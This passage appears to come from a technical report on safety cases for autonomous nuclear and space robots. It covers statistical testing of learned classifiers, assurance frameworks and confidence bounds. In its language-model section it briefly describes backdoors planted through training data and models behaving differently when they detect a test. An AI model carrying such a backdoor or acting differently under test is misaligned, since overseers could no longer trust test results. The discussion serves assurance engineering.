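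Reporting the results separately for each kind of water would reveal the weakness. Thirty encounters in murky water without a failure support an upper bound of only about 1 in 10 on the failure rate there, so murky water alone could add nearly 1 in 100 to the overall failure rate in use.

Splitting one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set doesn't help with this. As Adelard explains, the two halves share whatever deficiencies the collection has, so good test results show that the network fits the collection, not that it will work in the pond.

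Finally, the bound applies only to the version of the network that was tested. When engineers repair a fault in conventional software, they can often show that the change affects only a few functions and retest only those. Retraining changes a network's behaviour on all inputs. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, and that any change to the training is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. A new camera or new lighting in the pond can also make the old test data irrelevant, even if the network stays the same.

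A new version of the network should not get credit for the previous version's test results on the assumption that it is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that assumption for conventional software in safety-critical uses, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure arising from it. For the pond robot, that means another 6,000 clean encounters. These should be new encounters, because once the team has looked at the network's misses and retrained it to get them right, the old test set has in effect become training data.

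### Weighting the results by use

Engineers can test a much larger share of encounters in murky water than occurs in use, then multiply the miss rate in each kind of water by that water's share of real encounters. With 1,500 encounters in murky water and 9,000 in clear water, all without a miss, the upper bounds on the miss rates are about 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. If murky water makes up 10% of use, the weighted total is 0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.00033, or about 5 in 10,000. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. This method takes more tests than a simple random sample, but the engineers can recalculate the total when conditions change. If murky water rises to 30% of encounters, the total becomes about 8 in 10,000 and claim 2 is no longer supported.

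Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, took this idea much further. Instead of two kinds of water, they divide all possible inputs into very small cells and compute:

`failure rate = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (error rate in cell i)`

The cells have to be smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, so that a single label should be right for a whole cell. The engineers estimate each cell's share of use from the density of recorded data around it. They estimate its error rate by generating random inputs inside the cell and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. These tests provide evidence about robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the answer. Dong and colleagues believed their method was the first to use both kinds of evidence.

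The first test used points in a square, with 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30%. Weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes in a region where the data were also dense. For a network that reads handwritten digits, weighting lowered the estimate considerably.

On held-out test points in the square, however, the classifier was wrong 1.8% of the time, nearly four times the weighted estimate. On a second set of points with sparser training data, it was wrong 8% of the time, compared with an estimate of 0.83%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of the classifiers. But most cells contain no recorded data, and the method labels an empty cell by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as right throughout. In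 the pond, if the classifier took every murky image of a rack in such a cell for open water, the cell would look perfectly safe.

Photographs have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to a short list of numbers, estimated the pattern of use from those, and checked only a sample of regions around known images. They applied this version to a simulated underwater robot that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on deliberately disturbed images, improved the robot's estimated reliability. It also improved the estimate for a network that classifies everyday photographs, but that network's error on ordinary test photographs rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. Which figure matters more depends on whether real images differ from the recorded ones in the way that the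 method's random disturbances do, and the changes caused by sediment and glare probably don't resemble those disturbances.

The method makes seven stated assumptions, including that the recorded data reflect real use. Dong and colleagues admit that this assumption is often false, because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category. Their work is most useful today for showing what an assessor would need to know to turn robustness results into a failure rate. A simple count of fresh, correctly labelled encounters is easier to defend than this method as the source of the number in claim 2.

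### Arguing for the conditions in stages

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It gives engineers a place in the assurance case to argue for each of these conditions. Each of its six stages has its own argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation.

The team first takes a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole robot, such as "report obstacles in time to stop". In the second stage, it restates this as something a network can meet or fail, perhaps a maximum miss rate for racks two metres away, across a stated range of water clarity and viewing angles. In the third, it writes down what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divides the data into separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and verification. The developers then train the network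 and record their choices. In the fifth stage, the team verifies the network on the verification set, which the developers must not have used. Finally, the team installs the network in the robot and checks that the assumptions from the earlier stages still hold. If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

The pond robot's murky water problem belongs in the second and third stages of AMLAS. If the requirements include water clarity, a reviewer can see that 30 murky encounters are too few. Otherwise, the team can complete all six stages and still make the same mistake. AMLAS provides a structure for the argument, but the engineers choose the numbers.

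Some doubt about the conditions will remain however the team arranges the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a pattern for including this doubt in their argument templates for autonomous vehicles, written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The assessor starts with the statistical confidence in a claim, collects the defeaters (reasons to doubt the assumptions), and derives a new confidence from both. If the tests give 95% confidence in claim 2, and the assessor has a further 3% doubt about the labels and 5% about the operational profile, adding up the doubts leaves at least 87% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic, and expect assessors will often just judge whether each defeater still matters.

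### The classifier's own confidence

Many classifiers attach a score to each answer, such as "obstacle, 0.97", and a robot could use these scores to stop whenever the one for open water was too low. Adelard advises against relying on them in operation, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the real probability of a correct answer. Developers either train the network to produce the scores, like any other output, or derive them from its answers to similar inputs, so 0.97 may not mean a 97% probability of being right. Checking a score also takes as much work as checking a failure rate. To support the claim that answers with a score of 0.999 are wrong at most 1 time in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 correct answers with that score and no wrong ones.

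Conformal prediction, which Bloomfield and colleagues list among their confidence measures, uses a score without treating it as a probability. For the pond robot, the engineers could record the obstacle score in 1,999 encounters with racks and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. If the next encounter comes from the same mix, each of the 2,000 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the new score falls below the threshold is at most 1 in 2,000, the figure in claim 2. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated.

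This takes only 1,999 encounters instead of 6,000 clean ones, but the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over all the sets of 1,999 encounters that the engineers might have collected. The one set they did collect has up to a 37% chance of giving a miss rate above 5 in 10,000. The threshold may also be useless, because a single very faint rack can push it so low that the robot stops in open water. And because the guarantee averages over the whole mix of encounters, it could hold even if the classifier misses a large share of racks in murky water.

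### Language models

Suppose the pond robot also has a language model that reads the operator's typed messages and passes predicates such as "stop requested" to the symbolic core. A demand is now a message that asks the robot to stop, and a failure is a demand that doesn't produce that predicate. The 3/*n* bound still applies, but each of its conditions is harder to meet.

Engineers can list the main things that make racks hard to see, but they have no comparable list of the ways a person might ask a robot to stop. Logs of real messages are the best sample available, but they contain few emergencies. Adelard notes that abnormal situations are a very small part of operating data in general, and that they are often when people depend most on the safety function. An operator who types "no no back" may be making a kind of request that the logs don't contain.

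Because language models can be sensitive to wording, testers often write many versions of each request. This is a good way to find faults, but it inflates the number of tests. If a team rewords each of 30 requests 100 times to produce 3,000 messages, the number of independent tests is between 30 and 3,000, and the bound is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same message can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Repeating a message measures how reliable the model is on that message but doesn't enlarge the sample of messages.

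Judging the answers is easy if the model only picks predicates from a short list. If it also writes inspection reports, somebody has to read them, and wrong statements in them are often plausible. Teams may use a second model as a judge to save time, but the bound on the failure rate has to allow for failures the judge misses. If the judge catches 80% of failures, 6,000 outputs with no detected failures support a bound of 3/(0.8 × 6,000), or about 6 in 10,000 instead of 5 in 10,000. The 80% has to come from tests on known failures. The correction also assumes that the judge catches 80% of this model's failures, which is doubtful if the two models learned from similar data.

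The robot's operator may not control the model. Adelard notes that most commercial uses start from a model that another company has trained, often on data of unknown origin. If the supplier replaces the model behind an online service, the robot no longer uses the model that was tested. The operator can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy, or by refusing each update until the new version has passed the tests. Training data of unknown origin could also introduce a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave in specific circumstances. Random testing is almost useless against a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase, because thirty thousand ordinary messages are unlikely to contain it. An attacker who knows the phrase can send it on the first attempt.

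A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. The results then describe its behaviour under test conditions, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't make them more representative of real use. Researchers have seen language models produce text stating that they were being tested. Suppose a new version of the robot's model misses fewer stop requests than the old one on the same messages, but its written reasoning also includes more remarks that the messages look like a test. The lower failure rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

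For the pond robot, the engineers could feed the model live messages from operators while a person continues to control the robot, and compare the model's predicates with what the person did. These messages are real, so they contain no signs of a test. However, the sample grows only as fast as operators ask the robot to stop. At ten such messages a day, collecting the 6,000 that claim 2 would require would take more than a year and a half.

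## How have cases for nuclear and space robots joined the two kinds of evidence?

The case needs a side-claim to combine the proof about the pond robot's core with the test record of the robot's classifier. This side-claim is that when the robot meets an obstacle, the core almost always holds the belief "obstacle ahead" in time to stop.

Suppose the robot meets an obstacle. Let *B* mean that the core holds the belief from the last moment at which the robot can still stop, and let *F* mean that the core commands forward thrust after that moment. Then:

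`P(F) = P(F and B) + P(F and not B) ≤ 0 + P(not B)`

If claim 1 is true, the first term is zero. The second term can't exceed the chance that the belief is missing or late, which engineers have to estimate by testing. If that chance is at most 5 in 10,000, the core drives on in no more than 5 in 10,000 encounters with an obstacle.

*P*(not *B*) can be higher than the classifier's miss rate in claim 2, since it also includes lost and late messages.

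Published cases for nuclear and space robots rarely use test results to show that the robot's beliefs match the world. Some make a safety claim that doesn't depend on the learned component, and others assume that perception is correct. Most concern hypothetical robots or laboratory prototypes, so they would have little test evidence in any case.

### Keeping the learned component out of the safety claim

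The top claim in Anderson and Dennis's safety case is that the robot is adequately safe for surveying a storage pond. Six branches support it: a study comparing the robot with the alternatives, the hazard analysis, the derivation of safety requirements, the design's compliance with them, the site's safety management, and compliance with standards and good practice.

They estimate that a collision would cause a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts, based on experience of this kind of environment. A real case would use the site operator's own experience. They think the same kinds of protection would be suitable for doses up to 20 millisieverts, so the argument covers a fairly mild hazard. The design branch of the case offers two alternative ways to prevent a collision.

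Method 1 surrounds the robot with contact whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a microswitch, which opens a safety relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The whiskers are a guard, a simple protective device separate from the controller. Because they are simple, a team can predict what they will do and assign them a failure rate. They must be longer than the distance the robot drifts once the power is off, which a team could measure in a tank.

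This method needs neither a proof about the core nor a low failure rate for the classifier, but Anderson and Dennis ask for a minimal claim that the whiskers won't have to act too often. Frequent contact would wear them out and might encourage operators to ignore or disable them. The claim needs little evidence. If the robot only has to avoid 9 obstacles in 10 by itself, about 30 encounters without whisker contact would support the claim with 95% confidence. The drawback is that the whiskers can only stop the robot, whereas a more capable system might steer around the obstacle or back away.

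Method 2 makes the autonomous system part of the protection. A rule-based controller decides how to avoid the obstacle, and engineers prove that its rules avoid it. The controller gets its information from an image classifier and a conventional collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic sensor or a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. A 1-out-of-2 vote combines the two, so a detection by either triggers avoidance.

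The safety claim about detection depends only on the collision sensor. Anderson and Dennis think it isn't currently feasible to make such a claim about a machine-learned classifier. The sensor's developers would follow IEC 61508. The evidence for the sensor would come from good development practice and independent checks of the finished software, which can include statistical testing.

Because of the vote, the assurance case doesn't have to account for the classifier's misses. The robot overlooks an obstacle only if both the classifier and the sensor miss it, so its miss rate can't be higher than the sensor's. If the sensor misses at most 5 obstacles in 10,000, the robot also misses at most 5, even if the camera lens is completely covered.

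A false alarm is usually harmless if the robot only stops, but Method 2 also lets it steer away or reverse. If the classifier reports a rack that isn't there, the robot might reverse into a real one that a forward-facing sensor can't detect. Method 2 therefore needs a further claim that evasive action is safe even when the alarm is false. A sensor that covers every direction could support this claim, together with a proof that the core moves only in directions the sensor reports as clear.

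Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that Method 1 is usable now, and think Method 2 could follow in the medium term. They attribute the delay mainly to a lack of suitable languages and tools, not to the method. MCAPL, the framework they would use for the proof, is academic software that depends on Java, and they would prefer a programming language and operating system built for safety-critical real-time work. They also accept that a gap remains wherever people want the safety claim to rely partly on the autonomy itself.

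Several nodes in the case are placeholders for documents that only a real deployment could supply. Because the robot is hypothetical, nobody has failure data for its whiskers or its sensor. The case is useful as a plan for the argument, and it shows that the version usable today does not join a proof to test statistics.

Similarly, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting the safety claims in a nuclear robot's case to specific parts of the system, and calls for high-integrity equipment such as LiDAR to prevent collisions.

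A second nuclear example is the glovebox, a sealed container in which people handle radioactive material through thick built-in gloves. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that access is often awkward and that something may pierce the gloves, so engineers want robot arms to do the work. The consultancy Adelard wrote a mock assurance case for an AI-controlled arm in a glovebox, as part of a trial described in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

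The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. This follows from the claim that the system meets its requirements and an explicit side-claim that meeting them makes it acceptable. The claim about meeting the requirements splits into one part for the system as first installed and one for its future.

The side-claim there concerns the requirements, so it doesn't establish whether the arm's cameras are right. But the split over time would be useful for the pond robot, whose classifier may perform worse once the lamps have aged. Participants in the trial noted that some tests normally done at the factory may have to move to the site, because performance depends on conditions such as lighting.

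The participants didn't think it was currently possible to make a numerical claim about the AI component. Their main engineering proposal was to replace the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm might exert. The claim that the arm can't break the container would then depend on the arm's maximum force and the strength of the walls, both of which engineers can calculate or measure.

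A space experiment gave a neural network a similarly limited role. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), the network generated starting trajectories for Astrobee, a robot on the International Space Station, and a conventional optimiser handled the dynamics and the safety constraints. A poor starting trajectory might waste time or leave the optimiser without a solution, but the network doesn't determine whether a path satisfies the constraints. The constraints still have to describe the robot's surroundings correctly, and several other cases assume that they do.

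### Assuming that perception is correct

Abeywickrama and colleagues studied a nuclear inspection robot that visits four waypoints in a store and measures the radiation at each. A program called a safety wrapper runs between the navigation software and the motors. It lets the robot patrol at full speed until a reading passes a first threshold, then slows it down. If a reading passes a second threshold, the wrapper halts the robot, which waits for someone to retrieve it.

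The case has no learned component, which the researchers leave to future work, and all its evidence is formal. They used RoboChart and the checker FDR to show that the wrapper can never reach a state with no way forward, checking 209 states. They used PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its route. Their software turns the PRISM results into an argument whose top goal is that the verified properties hold. This is a much narrower claim than that the robot is safe.

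PRISM can calculate these probabilities only if somebody supplies the probability of each event in the store. The researchers set these as constants, without giving a source: 0.01 for straying into a forbidden zone on any move and, at each stop, 0.08 for a warning-level reading and 0.02 for a critical one. A mission has at most four moves, so the calculated chance of entering a forbidden zone is at most 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%. If the constant were 0.001, it would be about 0.4%. The model also draws a new radiation level at each stop, but a real hot spot tends to stay where it is, so a robot that encounters one on one patrol will probably encounter it again on the next.

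The generated argument has no goal to justify the 0.01, and test evidence would fit naturally under one. A team could run the robot through several hundred trial moves, use the upper bound on its error rate in place of 0.01, and attach the trial report to a separate goal. The calculation and the trials would then both support the top claim, and a reviewer could challenge either one.

The model cannot represent a wrong sensor reading, because its PRISM code uses one variable for both the radiation at the robot's location and the reading on which the wrapper acts. To represent a sensor that missed 1 critical level in 100, the model would need a second variable for the reading and a probability that the two differ. Without these, the side-claim that links perception to the core is built into the model as a certainty.

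One formula also doesn't match the researchers' description of it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode. The formula actually requires every mission to include a moment when the radiation reading is at warning level and the robot is in that mode. With the constants above, about 63% of missions finish without any raised reading, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly.

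Engineers mark unfinished parts of this argument by hand. They can label a goal as waiting for evidence, or set a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, below which the goal reopens for review. The monitors that would act on these labels during operation are also future work.

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues described a case for an imaginary inspection rover that visits hot spots on an indoor grid. They required that it never run out of battery, never collide with an obstacle and visit every hot spot it can reach. They used FRET, a NASA tool, to translate requirements from restricted English into temporal logic. They then used CoCoSim to check whether the properties of the components imply a requirement on the whole rover, and AdvoCATE to assemble the results into an argument that the design deals with each hazard.

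The battery proof took less than 20 seconds. The hot-spot proof worked only on small grids. It took about nine hours on a four-by-four grid and gave no result after two days on a five-by-five grid. Bourbouh and colleagues did not prove the collision requirement for the whole rover, because the vision component, which detects obstacles, had no model in CoCoSim. They also mention the complexity of the specification.

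For the planning software alone, they did prove that no planned path includes a cell listed as an obstacle:

`p ∈ PlanSet ∧ x ∈ p ⇒ x ∉ Obs`

`Obs` is the planner's set of obstacle locations, so this is much like claim 1 for the pond robot. If the vision component misses an obstacle, the obstacle's cell never enters `Obs` and the planner may send the rover through it. CoCoSim can now handle an unimplemented component if someone states what it guarantees. The team could perhaps have derived the collision requirement by assuming that the vision component reports every obstacle. Readers can see more of what is missing because the team left the requirement unproved.

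Bourbouh and colleagues explicitly state one version of the side-claim, the requirement that the position the rover recognises is its actual physical position. They assign it to physical testing and observe that everything depends on it. There was no full rover to test, so the case is interim, and diamonds in the diagram mark its undeveloped parts.

They also added a component that checks the map. It compares the starting position reported by the vision component with the known one, and checks that no cell contains both an obstacle and a hot spot. These checks can catch some gross errors, but they can't detect an obstacle that the vision component misses, because the map is still consistent without it. The study doesn't describe how the vision component works or identify any component as learned.

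In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues verified software that chooses where a robot arm should grip the engine nozzle of a spent rocket stage. Their proof covers part of the perception software itself. They organised the work as a hierarchy of requirements instead of a full assurance case. The two top-level requirements are that the spacecraft grasps the target at the best point and draws it closer, and that it doesn't collide with the target.

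The software turns a depth image into a cloud of points, removes the background, groups the points into smooth patches and picks a grip. It uses no trained network, so each step has an explicit design that engineers can check. The researchers used Dafny, a tool that proves properties of programs, to show that the chosen grip is one of the candidates the software calculated, and that the selection step picks the candidate with the best angle score. The proof assumes that the camera supplies at least one point. It also uses simplified versions of the software's library functions, and exact real numbers instead of the rounded ones a computer uses.

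Some of the formal properties are weaker than their descriptions. One requirement is that the software generates "several" candidate grips, but the formula also holds if it generates none. Another is that the background filter never returns an empty point cloud. In the Dafny model, if every point is too far away, the filter returns the original cloud unchanged. That satisfies the requirement, but every point in the cloud is one the filter was supposed to remove.

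The project's best idea for joining proof and testing is to use the same requirements for both. The researchers generated monitors from the FRET requirements to check the system while it runs. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) presents the monitors as a way to address differences between the system's models and reality. The monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of physical hardware.

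Monitors provide less support for the side-claim. If the camera places the nozzle two centimetres from its true position, a monitor that relies on the same camera data has no independent measurement to check that against. One requirement is that the target stays motionless until the arm touches it, which no component of the spacecraft can ensure. This is an assumption about the debris, so the case needs evidence for it from another source.

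### Relying on the learned component

A strong container can keep a faulty arm from breaking out, but it can't ensure that the arm puts an object in the right place. If safety also depends on how well the arm does its task, the case needs evidence about the learned component.

Researchers at York have started to build such a case for a glovebox arm whose controller is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results over many attempts. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) lists the main safety requirements: the arm must classify and place objects correctly, handle them safely, complete its tasks reliably, and preserve the glovebox and the arrangement of its contents. The analysis assumes that the autonomous system has full responsibility for safety, without relying on manual correction, and that objects are already disentangled when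 the arm picks them up.

This case has no separate symbolic core, so it has no proof about rules to combine with the test results. Most of the arm's training takes place in a simulator because it needs far more practice than a laboratory can easily provide. The team therefore has to show that the simulated physics is accurate and that the simulated glovebox resembles the real one. They applied the AMLAS method to the controller and built a physical copy of the setup, with an industrial arm, a gripper and two depth cameras. As of June 2025, they still planned a more comprehensive round of AMLAS.

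York's companion method to AMLAS, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole robot rather than only the learned component. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Hume, 2024) describes SACE as a framework that applies systems engineering to planning and building safety cases for complex AI systems. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) uses SACE to build confidence in the initial design of a robotic glovebox that helps prepare and process nuclear material, and offers the result as an example for ONR's trial.

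The handover from SACE to AMLAS would be a good place for the side-claim. If AMLAS started from the safety requirement "the core holds the belief 'obstacle ahead' in time on all but 5 demands in 10,000", the evidence about the learned component would directly support the statement that the proof relies on. If the requirement were only "the classifier is accurate", somebody would still have to argue from the classifier's accuracy to that statement.

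The system most similar to the pond robot is an underwater vehicle, although it is neither a nuclear nor a space robot. It comes from an assured-autonomy project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues include it among their eleven case studies. The vehicle has to follow a pipe or cable and avoid obstacles. Neural networks interpret its sonar, and behaviour trees, which are explicit decision structures, manage its plans. The researchers broke down the mission objective using Goal Structuring Notation and diagrams that trace each hazard from its causes to its consequences.

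They verified the networks and also parts of the closed loop, in which a network's output steers the vehicle and so changes what it senses next. Simulation added evidence. During a mission, the software also calculates which positions the vehicle could reach despite currents and other disturbances. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues still list uncertainty about the environment, and the vehicle's partial view of it, as open problems. The calculation of reachable positions is useful only if its starting position is close enough to the true one, so the vehicle's case needs the same kind of side-claim as the rover's.

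Learned components are still unusual in this literature. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues classify machine learning as not central in eight of the eleven case studies, and do not mention language models in any of their descriptions.

### Stating the side-claim so that tests can support it

The table compares the cases that give enough detail about the step from the world to the software's decisions.

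| Case | Learned component | Claim that perception matches the world | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond robot, Method 2 (Anderson and Dennis) | Classifier, with no safety claim | Yes, for the conventional sensor | Planned development and checks of a hypothetical sensor |
| Nuclear store robot (Abeywickrama and colleagues) | None | No, the model treats readings as correct | None yet, monitors planned |
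| Inspection rover (Bourbouh and colleagues) | None named | Yes, for the rover's position | Left to physical tests |
| Debris grasping (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues) | None | In part, the camera must return a valid point cloud | Monitors and a testbed |
| Glovebox arm (Imrie and Stefanakos) | Controller | In part, as a requirement to classify objects correctly | An early application of AMLAS |

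None of these claims includes a rate. For the rover and the debris robot, one reason is the requirements language. The rover team listed probabilistic requirements as a future addition to FRET, so their requirement was that the recognised position *is* the physical position. No real sensor can always meet that requirement exactly. A usable side-claim has to state an acceptable error and how often the robot may exceed it.

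Before testing such a claim for the pond robot, the engineers have to decide what "obstacle ahead" means. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* lists what a spacecraft's clearance has to cover as it approaches a target: the error in its estimated position, the distance it travels towards the target while sensing and computing, the error in following its path, and its braking distance. Suppose the pond robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.4 seconds to process an image, so it travels 0.2 metres in that time. If the position error is at most 0.1 metres, the path error 0.05 and the braking distance 0.65, the total is 1 metre, and "obstacle ahead" has to be true whenever something in the robot's path is within that distance.

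A surveyed map then provides the test labels. A rack at 0.9 metres is labelled as an obstacle, and not reporting a rack at 5 metres isn't counted as a miss. If the team later installs a larger network that takes 0.8 seconds per image, the required distance grows to 1.2 metres. The rules and their proof stay the same, but the old labels no longer match the predicate.

The test should record the core's beliefs as well as the classifier's output. In each encounter, the engineers would check whether "obstacle ahead" was in the core's list of beliefs by the time the rack was 1 metre away, and whether it stayed in the list. This measures *P*(not *B*) directly, including failures caused by lost messages and slow processing. The 6,000 clean encounters required for claim 2 would then also support the side-claim at the same rate and confidence.

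The two kinds of error, missed obstacles and false alarms, need separate limits because their consequences differ. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a car misreading a give-way sign, where mistaking it for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph limit. If a pond robot can only stop, the side-claim needs a strict limit on missed obstacles but can allow more false alarms. If the robot takes evasive action, false alarms need a safety limit too.

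When a proof depends on an error bound instead of a true-or-false predicate, the side-claim takes a slightly different form. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes a backup controller, tested on a ground platform, that keeps a spacecraft's target in its line of sight. The guarantee holds if disturbances stay within an assumed bound. The spacecraft's navigation software supplies a covariance, which measures how widely its errors are likely to spread, but the covariance alone doesn't provide that bound.

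If position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, about 27 readings in 10,000 will be wrong by more than 3 centimetres. A proof that assumes a 3-centimetre bound doesn't apply to those readings. Widening the bound to 3.5 centimetres reduces the figure to about 5 in 10,000, but only if the errors still follow a normal distribution that far from the average. Large errors may have a separate cause, such as glare on a metal surface, in which case the covariance is a poor guide to how often they occur. Engineers would have to count them in tests under the lighting the spacecraft will meet.

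## Does the weakest component set the confidence of the whole argument?

The pond robot's case combines a well-supported claim about the core with a less certain claim about the classifier. The classifier largely determines the robot's failure rate. However, the assessor's confidence in the whole case should be no higher than their confidence in the claim about the classifier, and the right figure can be far lower.

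### Failure rates in series

Components are in series when the robot needs every one of them to work on each demand. If any component's failure leads to a collision, the robot's failure rate lies between two limits:

`largest single rate ≤ failure rate of the robot ≤ sum of the rates`

The robot collides at least as often as its worst component fails. The sum of the components' failure rates is an upper limit because it counts a demand twice if two components fail on it.

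For the pond robot, the sum is 8 in 10,000. The core contributes nothing to it, so further work on the proof can't reduce it. Halving the classifier's rate would reduce the total to 5.5, and halving the overrun rate would reduce it to 6.5. Improving the classifier is therefore the better use of effort, but reducing overruns would also help.

The worst component's failure rate is a poor estimate of the system's failure rate when many components are about equally reliable. Ten components that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 can make the system fail on 1 in 1,000.

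### Confidence in several claims at once

Suppose an assessor has 0.99 confidence in claim 1, about the core, and 0.95 in claim 2, about the classifier. The 0.95 is the confidence level of a test run without failures and doesn't account for doubts about the test conditions. The argument works only if both claims are true.

If claim 1 has a 0.99 probability of being true and claim 2 has a 0.95 probability, the probability that both are true is at most 0.95, because it can't exceed the probability of either claim alone. It is at least 0.94, because the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.06. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405.

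The same reasoning works for any number of claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ:

`max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n claims are true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)`

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound is correct when the doubts overlap completely, so that the more certain claims can be false only if the least certain one is false too. Some overlap is plausible for the pond robot, because misunderstanding what "obstacle ahead" means could spoil both the proof and the test labels. The lower bound is correct when no two claims can be false together.

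With two claims, the lower and upper limits on confidence in the conclusion are one percentage point apart, so the choice between them hardly matters. With ten claims at 0.95 each, confidence in the conclusion can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, and is 0.60 if the claims are independent. The weakest-link rule, under which confidence in a conclusion equals confidence in its least certain premise, gives 0.95, which is right only if the ten claims are either all true or all false together.

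The bounds apply to the probability that every premise is true, but the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If the classifier misses 6 obstacles in 10,000 instead of 5, claim 2 is false, but the robot's total of 9 in 10,000 still meets the target of fewer than 1 in 1,000. An assessor may therefore have more confidence in the top claim than the argument justifies, but needs other grounds for the extra confidence.

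The bounds also help in deciding where to spend effort. Raising confidence in the core from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the range from 0.94–0.95 to 0.949–0.95, while raising confidence in the classifier from 0.95 to 0.99 instead moves it to 0.98–0.99. With ten claims at 0.95, making one of them certain raises the lower limit from 0.50 to 0.55 and leaves the upper limit at 0.95.

The least certain premise may not concern a component. The pond robot's case also includes claim 3, about stopping distance, and the side-claim that a collision can happen in no other way. If the assessor has 0.95 confidence in claim 3 and 0.90 in the side-claim, the four doubts add up to 0.21, and confidence in the whole argument lies between 0.79 and 0.90. The side-claim now sets the upper limit, so neither a better proof nor more test images would raise it.

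### When doubt swamps the failure rate

People who assess a whole plant often want one failure probability for the robot that they can put into a larger calculation. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what that probability has to be if an expert can state only one belief, that the failure rate is at most *y*, with doubt *x*.

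The most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits this statement gives probability 1 − *x* to a failure rate of exactly *y* and probability *x* to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

`(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy`

With a doubt of 0.05 about a bound of 0.001, this comes to 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051. The expert claimed 1 failure in 1,000 demands, but the cautious probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 20, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. *x* and *y* play the same part in the formula, and the result can never be smaller than the doubt. An expert could justify 1 in 1,000 as the cautious figure by having 99.91% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000.

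The question arose from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. As Bishop and colleagues recall, the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. The formula gives the level of confidence in 1 in 10,000 that this reasoning would require.

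Doubt about the proof counts in this calculation, even though a perfect core adds nothing to the failure rate. If the pond robot's two claims together imply a failure rate of at most 0.001, and the doubts about them add up to 0.06, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 0.061. If better evidence for the proof raised confidence in the core to 0.999, that probability would fall to about 0.052.

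A record of successful operation justifies a much less pessimistic figure. The table uses Bishop and colleagues' results for an expert who is initially 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 5 in 10,000, the rate in claim 2. The last column is for an expert who also thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is perfect.

| Further demands, all successful | Worst case per 10,000, with no belief in perfection | Worst case per 10,000, with 90% belief in perfection |
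|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505 | 500 |
| 1 | 133 | 128 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

The figures fall quickly because a single success rules out a system that always fails. After ten successes, the worst remaining possibility is a classifier that misses about 1 obstacle in 11. If the expert has no belief in perfection, the worst case never falls below 5 in 10,000, because the expert has not said how likely lower rates are.

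We can reasonably believe that a small, verified core is perfect, but not that the classifier is, because some images of racks are ambiguous. The middle column therefore applies to the classifier.

Bishop and colleagues assume that the demands are typical of real use and that somebody judges every outcome correctly. If the 5% doubt is about whether those assumptions hold, more images from the same collection won't reduce it.

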